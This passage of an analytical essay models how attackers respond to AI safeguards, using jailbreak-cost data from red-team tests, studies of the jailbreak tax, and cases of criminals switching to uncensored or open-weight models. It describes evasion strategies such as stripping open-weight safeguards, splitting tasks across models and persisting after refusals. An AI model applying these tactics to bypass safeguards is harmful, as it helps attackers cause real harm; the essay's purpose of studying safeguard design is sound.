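Studies of car theft are more encouraging. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car, which police activate after a theft to find the vehicle. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied its spread across American cities and found that car theft fell sharply while other crimes did not change appreciably. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the working paper, every three transmitters installed in central cities prevented one theft a year. Car theft fell by 50% in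 Boston after Lojack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles, though other causes may have contributed.

Thieves couldn't tell which cars had the transmitter, so they couldn't simply choose a different car. In Mexico, thieves could identify the protected models because, from 2001, Ford installed Lojack in certain new models sold in four states and its dealers advertised it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to track thefts of the protected models, the same models in other states, and other makes and models. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the scheme rose by about 22 a year, so the net reduction was about 97 a year.

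Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past because displacement would have distorted a comparison between groups. If he had used the unprotected states as a control group, the 22 extra thefts there would have been added to Lojack's apparent benefit, raising it to 141. A developer who compares attacks on its own model with attacks on a competitor's can make the same mistake.

The third device, the engine immobiliser, prevents a thief from starting a car without its key. Manufacturers made it standard in different models at different times from 1995 onwards, and the European Union required it in all new cars from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used these differences in timing to separate the device's effect from those of a car's age and the year of the theft. They studied 24 models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008.

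Theft fell by 72% for cars with an immobiliser and rose by 26% for older cars without one, though the estimate of the rise is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted the rise from the fall to get a net fall of 46%, which is rough because it ignores how many cars were in each group. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net fall at 40% and estimates that fitting immobilisers to 34 cars, at €50 each, prevented one theft.

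### Why displacement differed

These results fit the switching calculation fairly well. A terrorist group that wants publicity or hostages can get them without a plane, so its best alternative to hijacking may be nearly as good. Someone who steals cars for parts can't replace one model with another so easily. In Mexico, the thieves went to other states for the same models, and Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that they switched to other models.

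In the Netherlands, the same anti-theft device left different thieves with very different alternatives. Professionals who wanted fairly new cars to resell soon ran out of unprotected ones, while joyriders could keep taking old cars for years.

The law required immobilisers in every new car, and the older cars without them were gradually scrapped. Safeguards on AI models lack both advantages, because developers choose their own safeguards and people can keep copies of an open-weight model indefinitely while waiting for a better one.

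An attacker can also stay on the same model and switch to a different kind of harm, as the hijackers switched to kidnapping. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about safeguard testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. An attacker who wants to cause harm of any sort might switch to those other requests, but switching is no use to one who needs help with a particular pathogen.

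### Open-weight models with their safeguards removed

Anyone who has an open-weight model can remove its safeguards by changing the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Davies reported much less progress in protecting open-weight models than closed ones. One person can also remove the safeguards and share the modified model. An attacker who downloads it needs almost no effort to break the alternative, so C₂ is close to zero, and pays mainly for computing. The switching point is then roughly equal to the capability gap.

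The phishing service EvilTokens and the "hacker AI" with the leaked source code both used open-weight models, so such models are good enough for some criminal work. These cases don't show how common this use is, because a copy running on a criminal's own computer sends no logs to its developer.

One could conclude that safeguards on closed models are futile. If an open-weight model does a job equally well, there is no capability gap, and a safeguard on a closed model only sends the attacker elsewhere while still blocking some ordinary users' requests. Any current gap may not last, since later open-weight models will be able to do what only closed ones can do today. Anthropic's finding about the Fable 5 jailbreak also supports this conclusion, because if weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get.

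Safeguards on the best model can protect people even if a blocked criminal switches to another model, because the other model helps him less. If the best model's help is worth $20,000 to him and the other's is worth $2,000, he loses 90% of the value by switching, even if he makes as many requests as before. He has a reason to switch if getting past the safeguards would cost him more than the $18,000 difference.

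Which argument is right depends on the task. In late 2026 the best closed models are still ahead of the best open-weight ones, but a developer can't infer V₁ − V₂ for a particular kind of misuse from that general lead. Suppose the closed model gets each step of a project right 95% of the time and the open one 85%. That difference hardly matters for a single phishing email. But if a project has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, the closed model succeeds 36% of the time and the open one 4%. A modest difference in ability can therefore produce a large gap on long projects, though the gap shrinks if the attacker can notice and correct mistakes.

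The gap also shrinks if the attacker can divide the work. Suppose the closed model refuses only 2 of the 20 steps, because the other 18 look harmless. An attacker who uses the open model for those two steps and the closed one for the rest succeeds 29% of the time, not far below the 36% from breaking the safeguards. EvilTokens divided its work similarly, using an OpenAI model for translation and open-weight models for its riskiest writing. The developer could restore the gap by refusing more of the harmless-looking steps, but ordinary users need help with those too.

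Safeguards on a closed model delay some attackers until open-weight models catch up, and that delay helps more against some dangers than others. If a closed model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can give defenders access first, and they can repair many of the flaws before an open-weight model can find them. For other dangers, such as some biological weapons, there is nothing comparable to repair, so the danger may be almost as great when open-weight models catch up. Even then, the safeguards will have prevented the attacks that would have happened in the meantime, and governments may have used the time to prepare.

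I think the futility argument is therefore strong for phishing and other simple jobs, but weak for projects that need the best model throughout.

### What one developer's safeguards do to another

When attackers leave one closed model for another, some of the harm moves to the second developer's model. Suppose 1,000 attackers each cause $100 of harm with model A. Its developer adds safeguards that drive away 600 of them, and half of those move to model B, where they cause $80 of harm each. Harm through model A falls by $60,000, but harm through model B rises by $24,000, so total harm falls by only $36,000. If developer A counts only misuse of its own model, it overestimates the benefit of its safeguards by two thirds.

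Economists have studied the same problem between countries. *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2009) models two countries that face the same terrorist group. In the model's defensive stage, the total threat is fixed, so defence only determines which country the group attacks. If the group has no preference between them, each country's share of the attacks equals the other country's share of total defence.

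Suppose the attacks would do 100 units of damage in total and each unit of defence costs 1. Each country then spends 25 and still suffers half of the attacks, so together they spend 50 without preventing any damage. If each country also had citizens or property in the other, and so lost half a unit for every unit of damage done there, each would spend only 12.5.

The two defenders are in a ratio contest, each trying to be the less attractive target. The country that can defend itself more cheaply responds to extra defence abroad by adding its own, while the other country responds by cutting back. AI developers might behave similarly, with their shared interest in avoiding new regulation corresponding to the countries' property abroad. But the conclusion that defence is jointly worthless follows from the assumption that attackers never give up or do less damage elsewhere. If the other model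 is much weaker, moving an attacker to it does reduce harm.

Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, adds users to the problem. Two platforms, such as office suites or social networks, compete for users, who benefit from being where other users are. Hackers choose which platform to attack, and quitting isn't an option. Let s be platform 1's share of users, v what is at stake in an attack, k the hacker's cost, and m the probability that the platform is monitoring when the attack comes. A hacker's gain from choosing platform 1 over platform 2 is

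s · (v₁ − k₁ − 2v₁m₁) − (1 − s) · (v₂ − k₂ − 2v₂m₂).

The factor of 2 appears because monitoring turns a hacker's gain of v into a loss of v, a difference of 2v. Raising m₁ makes platform 1 less attractive to hackers, so its defence is a strategic substitute for attacks on it. Raising m₂ instead pushes hackers towards platform 1.

Better security also attracts users, who in turn attract hackers. Suppose v is 10 and k is 1 on both platforms, and each platform monitors 20% of the time and has half the users. Hackers are then indifferent between them. If platform 1 doubles its monitoring to 40%, hackers prefer platform 2. But if the improvement raised platform 1's share of users above five sixths, they would prefer platform 1 despite its better defences. Arce notes that we can't tell from theory alone whether a larger market share attracts hackers, but cites a range of studies in which larger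 or more prominent organisations suffered more attacks.

Arce also concludes that the platforms' defences are strategic complements, so that when one platform raises its defences, the other does too. Arce derives this from how much platform 1 must raise its monitoring to keep its market share when platform 2 raises its own. If users and hackers are evenly split, platform 1 must match the increase one for one. But this shows what platform 1 should do only if its goal is to keep its share, and in Arce's model its payoff doesn't depend directly on platform 2's monitoring.

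Much of this changes when attackers misuse AI models. Arce's platforms protect their own users, so those users have a reason to prefer the safer platform. Safeguards against misuse mostly protect other people, and a user whose harmless request is refused may leave for a less cautious competitor. A developer that strengthens its safeguards could then lose both attackers and customers to the same competitor. A model's popularity also matters less to someone who wants its help than to someone who wants to attack its users. People seeking help are drawn mainly by what the model can do, so a developer that releases a more capable model should expect more attackers even if its market share stays the same.

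The effect of a competitor's defences carries over best. In the opening example, the best model's switching point was $1,278 because its rival cost only $278 to break. If the rival's developer raised that cost to $5,278, the switching point would rise to $6,278. Stronger safeguards on the weaker model therefore make the best model's safeguards more useful, because attackers have less to gain by switching.

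This supports the case for a common minimum. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any leading model should withstand and relies only on defences that some developers already use. Suppose the criminal can choose between the best model, worth $20,000 to him, a rival worth $19,000, and an open-weight model worth $2,000 that costs almost nothing to use. If the best model costs $15,000 to break and the rival $278, he uses the rival and gains $18,722. If the rival also cost $15,000, he would return to the best model and gain $5,000. He settles for the open-weight model only when breaking the best model costs more than $18,000 and breaking the rival costs more than $17,000. Beyond that point, closed-model developers can't reduce his gain by making their models harder to break.

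## Measuring what an attack costs

Testers can estimate the average cost of a successful attack, C, by dividing the cost of an attempt, c, by its chance of success, q. They can't observe the value of success to an attacker, V, but they can compare C with plausible values of V to see who would attack and how those attackers would respond to stronger safeguards.

The exponential success function assumes that tries are independent and that the attacker fixes a budget in advance. The attacker's best effort is then ln(Vh/c)/h, where h is the success rate per unit of effort. The average cost of a success, C, is c/h, so effort multiplied by h equals ln(V/C). Stronger safeguards raise effort when ln(V/C) is above 1, which means V is more than about 2.7 times C.

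| Value of success | Effect of a slightly stronger safeguard |
|---|---|
| Below C | None, because the attacker stays away |
| Between C and 2.7 times C | Less effort |
| Above 2.7 times C | More effort |

In the ratio contest, the dividing line is a prize of 4 times C instead of 2.7 times C, with C measured at the first unit of effort. A rough estimate of C is therefore enough to tell which side of the line an attacker is on when the prize is 50 times C, but not when it is 3 times C.

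### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

The most detailed public estimates of C come from tests that FAR.AI ran in late June and July 2026 and reported in *AI Security Leaderboard*. The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

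To test these candidates, they drew on a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Automated graders checked whether each answer complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful content a full answer would include. To save money, they first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that again succeeded on half were tried on all 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

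| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Found among 500 expert choices | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every candidate. Newer models weren't always stronger. Expert choices produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better overall in the other domains.

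The first two costs are FAR.AI's spending on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. If each candidate counts as one attempt, q was 1.8% for Gemini and 6.3% for Grok, which puts c at about $5.00 for Gemini and $3.65 for Grok. Most of the difference in cost per jailbreak therefore came from q.

The expert's choices raised q to 46% for Gemini and 77% for Grok, respectively 26 and 12 times the rates for random search. The expert did best in the same domains as random search, so skill mostly made existing weaknesses easier to find. A developer that estimates C from random search will overestimate it for skilled attackers.

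### Why one model has several prices

FAR.AI's figures for Grok in the cyber domain range from $24 to $954, depending on the attacker's goal. The $24 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is again total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of them may be minor variations on the same idea. If working jailbreaks are clustered together, the first takes longer to find than if they were spread out.

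FAR.AI therefore also modelled an attacker who tries candidate jailbreaks one by one until confident that one is universal. The estimated cost is roughly the price of a query, times the queries needed to check a candidate, times the number of candidates tried, with an adjustment for near-duplicates. This attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and runs those that pass on about a hundred. In a second version, the attacker skips the screening and runs every candidate on about a hundred requests.

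| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

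Grok remained cheaper to break than Gemini in every setting FAR.AI tried, and both remained far cheaper to break than the other two models, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Which amount to use depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Someone who needs fifty dependable answers has reason to test a jailbreak thoroughly, while someone who needs one can stop as soon as a candidate jailbreak produces it.

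Chance and grading errors add further uncertainty. With 18 successes in 1,000 candidates, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's q runs from about 1.1% to 2.8%, so C could be from $180 to $440. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, the graders had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have missed some jailbreaks for this reason.

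The problem could be serious in biology, where the graders missed a third of real successes. If they missed a third for every candidate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. The bar could still be met, since ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 met it. Gemini also had unusually strong protection in biology. When the researchers sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, Google's systems blocked at least 97% of them before the model began to answer, compared with no more than 3% in the other domains. Both the filter and the graders may have contributed to the result for biology.

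### When testers find nothing

The $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound. None of the 1,000 random candidates worked, but that doesn't show that q is zero. If q were 0.3%, there would still be a 5% chance that none worked, so testers can be 95% confident only that q is below about 0.3%. FAR.AI therefore calculates the bound as if about three of the 1,000 had worked.

The bound is the same $14,200 wherever the search failed, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. It therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break than Grok in biology. A larger test that also found nothing would raise the bound even if the safeguards hadn't changed.

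The bound is better understood as a lower bound on the average cost of an attack than as the least an attacker would have to spend, which is how FAR.AI describes it. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending $1,400 or less.

The bound also covers only this kind of search. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because they cost too much to run across so many candidates. Adaptive attacks can succeed against models on which every fixed candidate fails. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

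### Newer models and less successful attackers

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results from November 2026, but it instead measures the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with a harmful request, whether or not the same jailbreak would work on others.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
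|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are direct estimates of q for a single answer. An attacker with the same mix of attacks would need about 71 attempts to get help with chemical weapons from Astra and 18 from Neon. The table can't show whether either model is stronger than those FAR.AI tested, because the attacks and the definition of success differed.

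Averages like these also hide large differences between attackers. In one set of contest totals on the tracker, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. Only 1,179 of the people ever succeeded. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, 94% of those who sent 100 messages would have succeeded at least once. Participants sent over 1,200 on average, so the 74% who never succeeded must have been much less skilled than the rest or have given up early. A developer who applied the 2.8% rate to everyone would overestimate the threat from most of these people and underestimate it from the best.

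### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the effort an attack takes in hours of work by its own experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

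If an expert's time is worth $150 an hour, the cost rose from $25 to $1,050. That would deter someone who valued success at $500, but someone who valued it at $20,000 would still attack and be willing to spend longer.

The roughly 40-fold rise is imprecise because it compares one search on each system, and search times vary a lot by chance. If they follow the exponential model, two equally strong systems would show a rise at least this large about 2% of the time. The second system was therefore probably harder to break, but the true rise could easily be 10-fold or 100-fold.

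AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Safeguards have improved unevenly, with less progress outside biological misuse. In AISI's latest round of tests, basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

Finding a working jailbreak takes almost no effort for some models. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time. Almost any V is greater than C here, so a modest improvement in safeguards would mainly lead attackers to try a second or third time.

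Expert time probably understates the effort a novice would need. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack on the stronger system, but doesn't estimate how long.

### Counting computation

Measuring an attack in hours or dollars makes the result depend on who does the work or what they pay. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by counting the arithmetic operations an attack takes. Their total includes the operations for the target's answers, for any other model that helps write or judge the attempts, and for any calculations the attacker performs on the target's internals. A language model needs about 2NL operations to process a text, where N is the model's number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens, or word fragments.

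They then plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average number of operations used so far. They use this curve to find the computation needed to reach 50% success.

Most tests report the success rate after a fixed number of queries. Suppose one model complies at the first query and another only at the tenth. A test that allows ten queries gives both a 100% success rate, although the second takes ten times as many queries.

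Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with up to ten queries per request and found less extreme cases of the same problem. One attack succeeded against 99% of requests on a small model and 97% on a larger one from the same family. Reaching a 50% success rate took 15.5 trillion operations on the small model and 38.9 trillion on the larger one, two and a half times as many. Part of the gap arises because each query to a larger model takes more operations, even if the model is no better at refusing.

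A single success rate can also leave the sign of the cross-partial undetermined. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all requests within ten tries. Each try might have a 6.7% chance of success, so further tries remain worthwhile. Or the attack might work at once on half the requests and never on the rest, so further tries are useless. These cases correspond to the exponential function and the product form, respectively, so the same safeguard improvement could have opposite effects on effort. Measuring success rates at two or three budgets would distinguish them. Budgets at which success is far from both 0% and 100% work better, since near those extremes a small error in the success rate produces a large error in q.

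The cost also depends on the attack. Extra safety training on one model lowered the success rates of two attacks, from 98% to 75% and from 86% to 83%, but raised the success rate of a third from 36% to 67%. A real attacker can choose the cheapest attack that works, so averaging over several attacks will usually overstate C. The cost differed by up to a factor of five between categories of harm within a single model.

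These counts are more useful for comparing models than for predicting who will attack. A modern data-centre chip can perform 39 trillion operations in under a second, so the computation in these small-model tests costs far less than a cent. The attacker's time and the price of access probably matter much more.

### What the answers are worth after a jailbreak

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, for example because the model has to follow complicated instructions while also solving the problem. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If a jailbreak reduces the value of success, V, by a fraction t, the attacker gains (1 − t) · V, and an attack is worthwhile only if that exceeds C.

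In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, reduced model performance. They gave five Claude models multiple-choice science tests with and without each jailbreak. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 running without a jailbreak on every test. An attacker who jailbreaks the best model can therefore get better answers than one who uses a weaker model normally.

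The tax was larger on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required knowledge. Jailbreaks that added more text to a request also tended to reduce quality more. Safeguards that force attackers to use elaborate jailbreaks can thus lower the value of success as well as q. But the strongest attack in the study, an automated one that Davies and colleagues published in 2026, got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on the tax for protection.

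Multiple-choice scores may understate the loss, because guessing alone gives a score of 25% on questions with four options. A model whose score falls from 80% to 60% loses a quarter of its score but more than a third of its margin above guessing.

Even a small tax can greatly reduce the chance of completing a long project. In the earlier example of a 20-step project that any mistake ruins, the closed model succeeded 36% of the time. A tax of 7.7% on each step would cut this to 7%, and a tax of 2% would cut it to 24%. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, Opus 4.6 lost 40% of its performance on a task that required it to act as an agent. The tax on a single answer is therefore a poor guide to the tax on a whole project, especially if the attacker can't recognise mistakes.

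As models improve, V tends to rise and the tax tends to fall, but C doesn't rise automatically. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. A developer that releases a more capable model with the same safeguards should therefore expect V/C to increase. Some attackers who would have stayed away will then attack, and others will move into the range where a slightly stronger safeguard makes them work harder.

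A new rating scheme may make some of these quantities easier to estimate. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and their ease of use. The first two affect V, and the third affects the effort needed to use a jailbreak. The scheme rates jailbreaks that someone has already found, so testers would still have to measure the effort needed to find them.

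### One deployment worked through

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a convenient example because FAR.AI's test produced a cost estimate rather than a bound. Random search cost $278 per universal jailbreak, counting only the fees for using the model. An attacker who already had FAR.AI's tools and whose time was free would gain by searching if they valued a jailbreak at more than $278.

Most attackers have other costs. Suppose each candidate also takes six minutes of work at $30 an hour, which adds $3, and replacing banned accounts adds an average of $1. A candidate then costs $9 instead of $5, and at a q of 1.8% the average cost of a jailbreak is $500. Suppose too that the jailbreak tax is 10%. The attacker may also face a fixed cost of $1,000, such as the cost of building the tools or a 1% chance of a punishment that they would pay $100,000 to avoid.

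| Costs included | Attack pays if V is above | Slightly stronger safeguards raise effort if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees only | $278 | $760 |
| Plus labour and accounts | $500 | $1,360 |
| Plus a 10% jailbreak tax | $556 | $1,510 |
| Plus a fixed cost of $1,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

The last row follows from the attacker's total gain, which is

(1 − t)V − C − C · ln[(1 − t)V / C].

An attacker's total gain exceeds the fixed cost of $1,000 only once V reaches about $2,500, which is well into the range where stronger safeguards increase effort. The fixed cost therefore keeps out everyone who would have responded to a slightly stronger safeguard with less effort. The remaining attackers work harder, or quit if the safeguard reduces their total gain below $1,000.

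Suppose one of them values success at $5,000 and the developer repeatedly halves q.

| Chance per candidate (q) | Candidates the attacker is willing to try | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 122 | 89% |
| 0.9% | 167 | 78% |
| 0.45% | 0 | 0% |

The first improvement makes this attacker try over a third more candidates, and the second makes them quit. A developer who stopped after the first would see more attacks and only slightly fewer successes. Much larger reductions than these seem possible, since the same kind of search cost at least 50 times as much against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as against Gemini.

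In this example, an attacker who could get $4,000 of the same $5,000 from another model would gain only $1,000 more from Gemini, so they wouldn't attack it.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the lower bound on C shows only that random search is unlikely to pay for an attacker who values success at less than about $14,000. It doesn't show whether stronger safeguards would raise or lower the effort of an attacker who values success more. If V is $100,000 and C is $14,200, stronger safeguards would raise effort, because V is seven times C. If C is $50,000, they would lower it, and if C is $200,000, the attacker already stays away. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs tests that find at least a few jailbreaks, probably by using experts or adaptive attacks.

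### How automation changes the estimates

Automation lets attackers replace labour with computation. In the Gemini example, automating the six minutes of work would cut the cost of a candidate from $9 to $6 and the average cost of a jailbreak from $500 to $333. With no fixed cost, an attack would be worthwhile for anyone with a V above $370, down from $556. The developer would have to reduce q from 1.8% to 1.2% to keep C at $500.

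Automation can also raise q. FAR.AI's expert did far better than random search by choosing building blocks that usually work. If someone built that knowledge into software, a novice could search with an expert's success rate. For Gemini, raising q from a random searcher's level to an expert's would reduce C far more than eliminating labour costs.

Some automated attacks take a lot of effort to run at first but little to reuse. Zhu and colleagues obtained 135 variants from a single run of the automated attack they tested. An estimate of C for these attacks has to separate the effort of the run from the effort of each later use, because someone who obtains the results can use them without repeating the run.

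Attackers can also reduce the risk of being caught by preparing an attack on their own copy of a model, which sends nothing to the target's developer. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed an attack on one open model and used it on another, where it succeeded on 15% of requests. That rate is low, but for attackers who prepare this way, the number of bans and the expected penalty may both be lower than estimates based on manual attempts.

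Developers can use the same tools. FAR.AI notes that its method could generate millions of test cases for training safeguards, which would lower q for the attacks those cases cover. Automation may therefore not make attacks cheaper overall, but estimates of c and q can quickly become outdated. FAR.AI's July figures predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so a developer would need to repeat the tests on its current system with current attack tools before using the results to set V thresholds.

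## Testing the prediction against what attackers do

Success functions and cost estimates predict how attackers will respond to a stronger safeguard, but only for an assumed value of success. To check the prediction, a developer has to watch what people do after the safeguard changes. Someone who gives up and someone who moves to another model both disappear from the developer's logs, so the developer needs more than its own total of attempts. It can tell these cases apart by tracking four counts: how many people attempt misuse, how many attempts each makes, how many succeed, and how much misuse takes place on other models.

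The table compares each count with what it would have been without the new safeguard. In "the test", hired testers put in the same effort before and after the safeguard is added.

| Hypothesis | People attempting | Attempts per person | Successes | Misuse of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers don't respond | Same | Same | Fall as much as in the test | Same |
| Strategic substitute | Same or fewer | Fewer | Fall more than in the test | Same |
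| Strategic complement | Same | More | Fall less than in the test | Same |
| Displacement | Fewer | Depends on who leaves | Fall more than in the test | More |

These predictions apply to attackers who decide in advance how much effort to make. For attackers who stop as soon as they succeed, the share who try again after a failure is a better measure than attempts per person. Even this share can mislead, because after safeguards are strengthened, skilled attackers who used to succeed at once also fail, and they may be more persistent than those who were already failing.

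The average number of attempts per user can also rise because less active users leave. Suppose 900 casual users make 2 attempts each and 100 determined users make 20 each, for an average of 3.8. If a safeguard drives away 800 of the casual users, the average rises to 11, although nobody is trying harder and total attempts have fallen by 42%. A developer can avoid mistaking this for increased effort by following the same people over time and counting those who leave as making zero attempts.

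Successful attacks are probably the hardest of the four to count, since a filter doesn't record the ones it misses. The developer needs a second check, such as a slower, more accurate model that rereads a sample of past conversations.

### Why blocked attempts are hard to interpret

Blocked requests are the easiest thing for developers to count, but the number depends heavily on the filter. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of which are attacks, and its filter blocks 900 of those. If the filter also blocks 0.38% of harmless requests, as Anthropic's first generation of filters did, it blocks about 38,900 requests a day in total. At the newest system's rate of 0.05%, the total is about 5,900. That is an 85% drop, even though the attackers haven't changed what they do. A filter that catches more attacks would push the total up, and so would more ordinary users.

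Automated retries inflate the count further. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after police seized websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. The researchers ran the page that replaced the seized sites, so they could log all visits. Bots made up about 15% of the traffic at first and 40–50% by the end. Months after the seizures, automated sessions rose to around 500 a day for six weeks, mostly because of software run by one customer, who had probably not noticed that the site was gone.

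Counts of banned accounts have similar problems. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week for distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's outputs to train a competing one. Bans rose sharply in the summer, which may mean that there was more copying or that OpenAI got better at finding it. The same operators may also have replaced banned accounts with new ones that were then banned too, which would have added to the count.

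OpenAI has since made one form of copying much harder. In its internal tests, attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*, 2026). At those rates, operators would need an average of about 500 attempts per success, up from about 2. Those who still found this worthwhile would make far more attempts, and the rest would stop. The summer's rise in bans isn't evidence of either response, because it came before both models.

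### What attackers' own logs show

The most direct evidence of what attackers do comes from records they didn't mean to publish. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, described prompt logs from people who had used AI tools for hacking, fraud and other work. Talos found that safeguards gave little protection, and that most of these people got models to comply without any sophisticated technique. If they usually succeeded, the prediction is that a slightly stronger safeguard would make them work harder.

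Two of the cases show what people did when a model refused. In one, a person with little understanding of programming was building software for denial-of-service attacks. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic software, when the person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The person kept pressing for a long time despite repeated refusals. They may have been unusually persistent because the project was almost finished, so the missing pieces were worth more to them than a first answer would be to someone just starting.

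The other was a Spanish-speaking operator looking for weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When a model refused, the operator spent a lot of time trying to persuade it and then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the operator's AI agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. The developer of the first model would have seen a burst of attempts and then none, which is the pattern expected from an attacker with a good alternative.

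These cases show that both responses happen, but not how often. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that people exposed the logs through security mistakes, so careful attackers are probably missing from the sample. Talos doesn't report how many people are in the sample or how many met a refusal, and some of the people in it may have been doing legitimate security research. Talos also didn't compare the same people before and after a safeguard changed, which a test of the cross-partial would require.

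Logs also overrepresent persistent people. Suppose the model refuses 100 people, of whom 90 give up after one attempt and 10 make 51 attempts each. Those 10 people make 85% of the attempts in the logs, even though most people gave up.

### After a refusal or a ban

Developers' reports on misuse include a few cases of what people did after a model refused a request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, and the user stopped sending requests. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

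By OpenAI's own counts, this refusal was a complete success, because the user made no further attempt to get help with the plan. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead anyway only because the user came back with a report to edit. The refusal may still have made the campaign less effective, but the evidence doesn't show whether it did. The related posts OpenAI found reached very few people, with no meme getting more than 108 views on one of the platforms, but the campaign might have done just as badly with ChatGPT's help.

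Bans don't always end an operation either. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. The operator who broke into Mexican government agencies also continued after Anthropic's model first refused.

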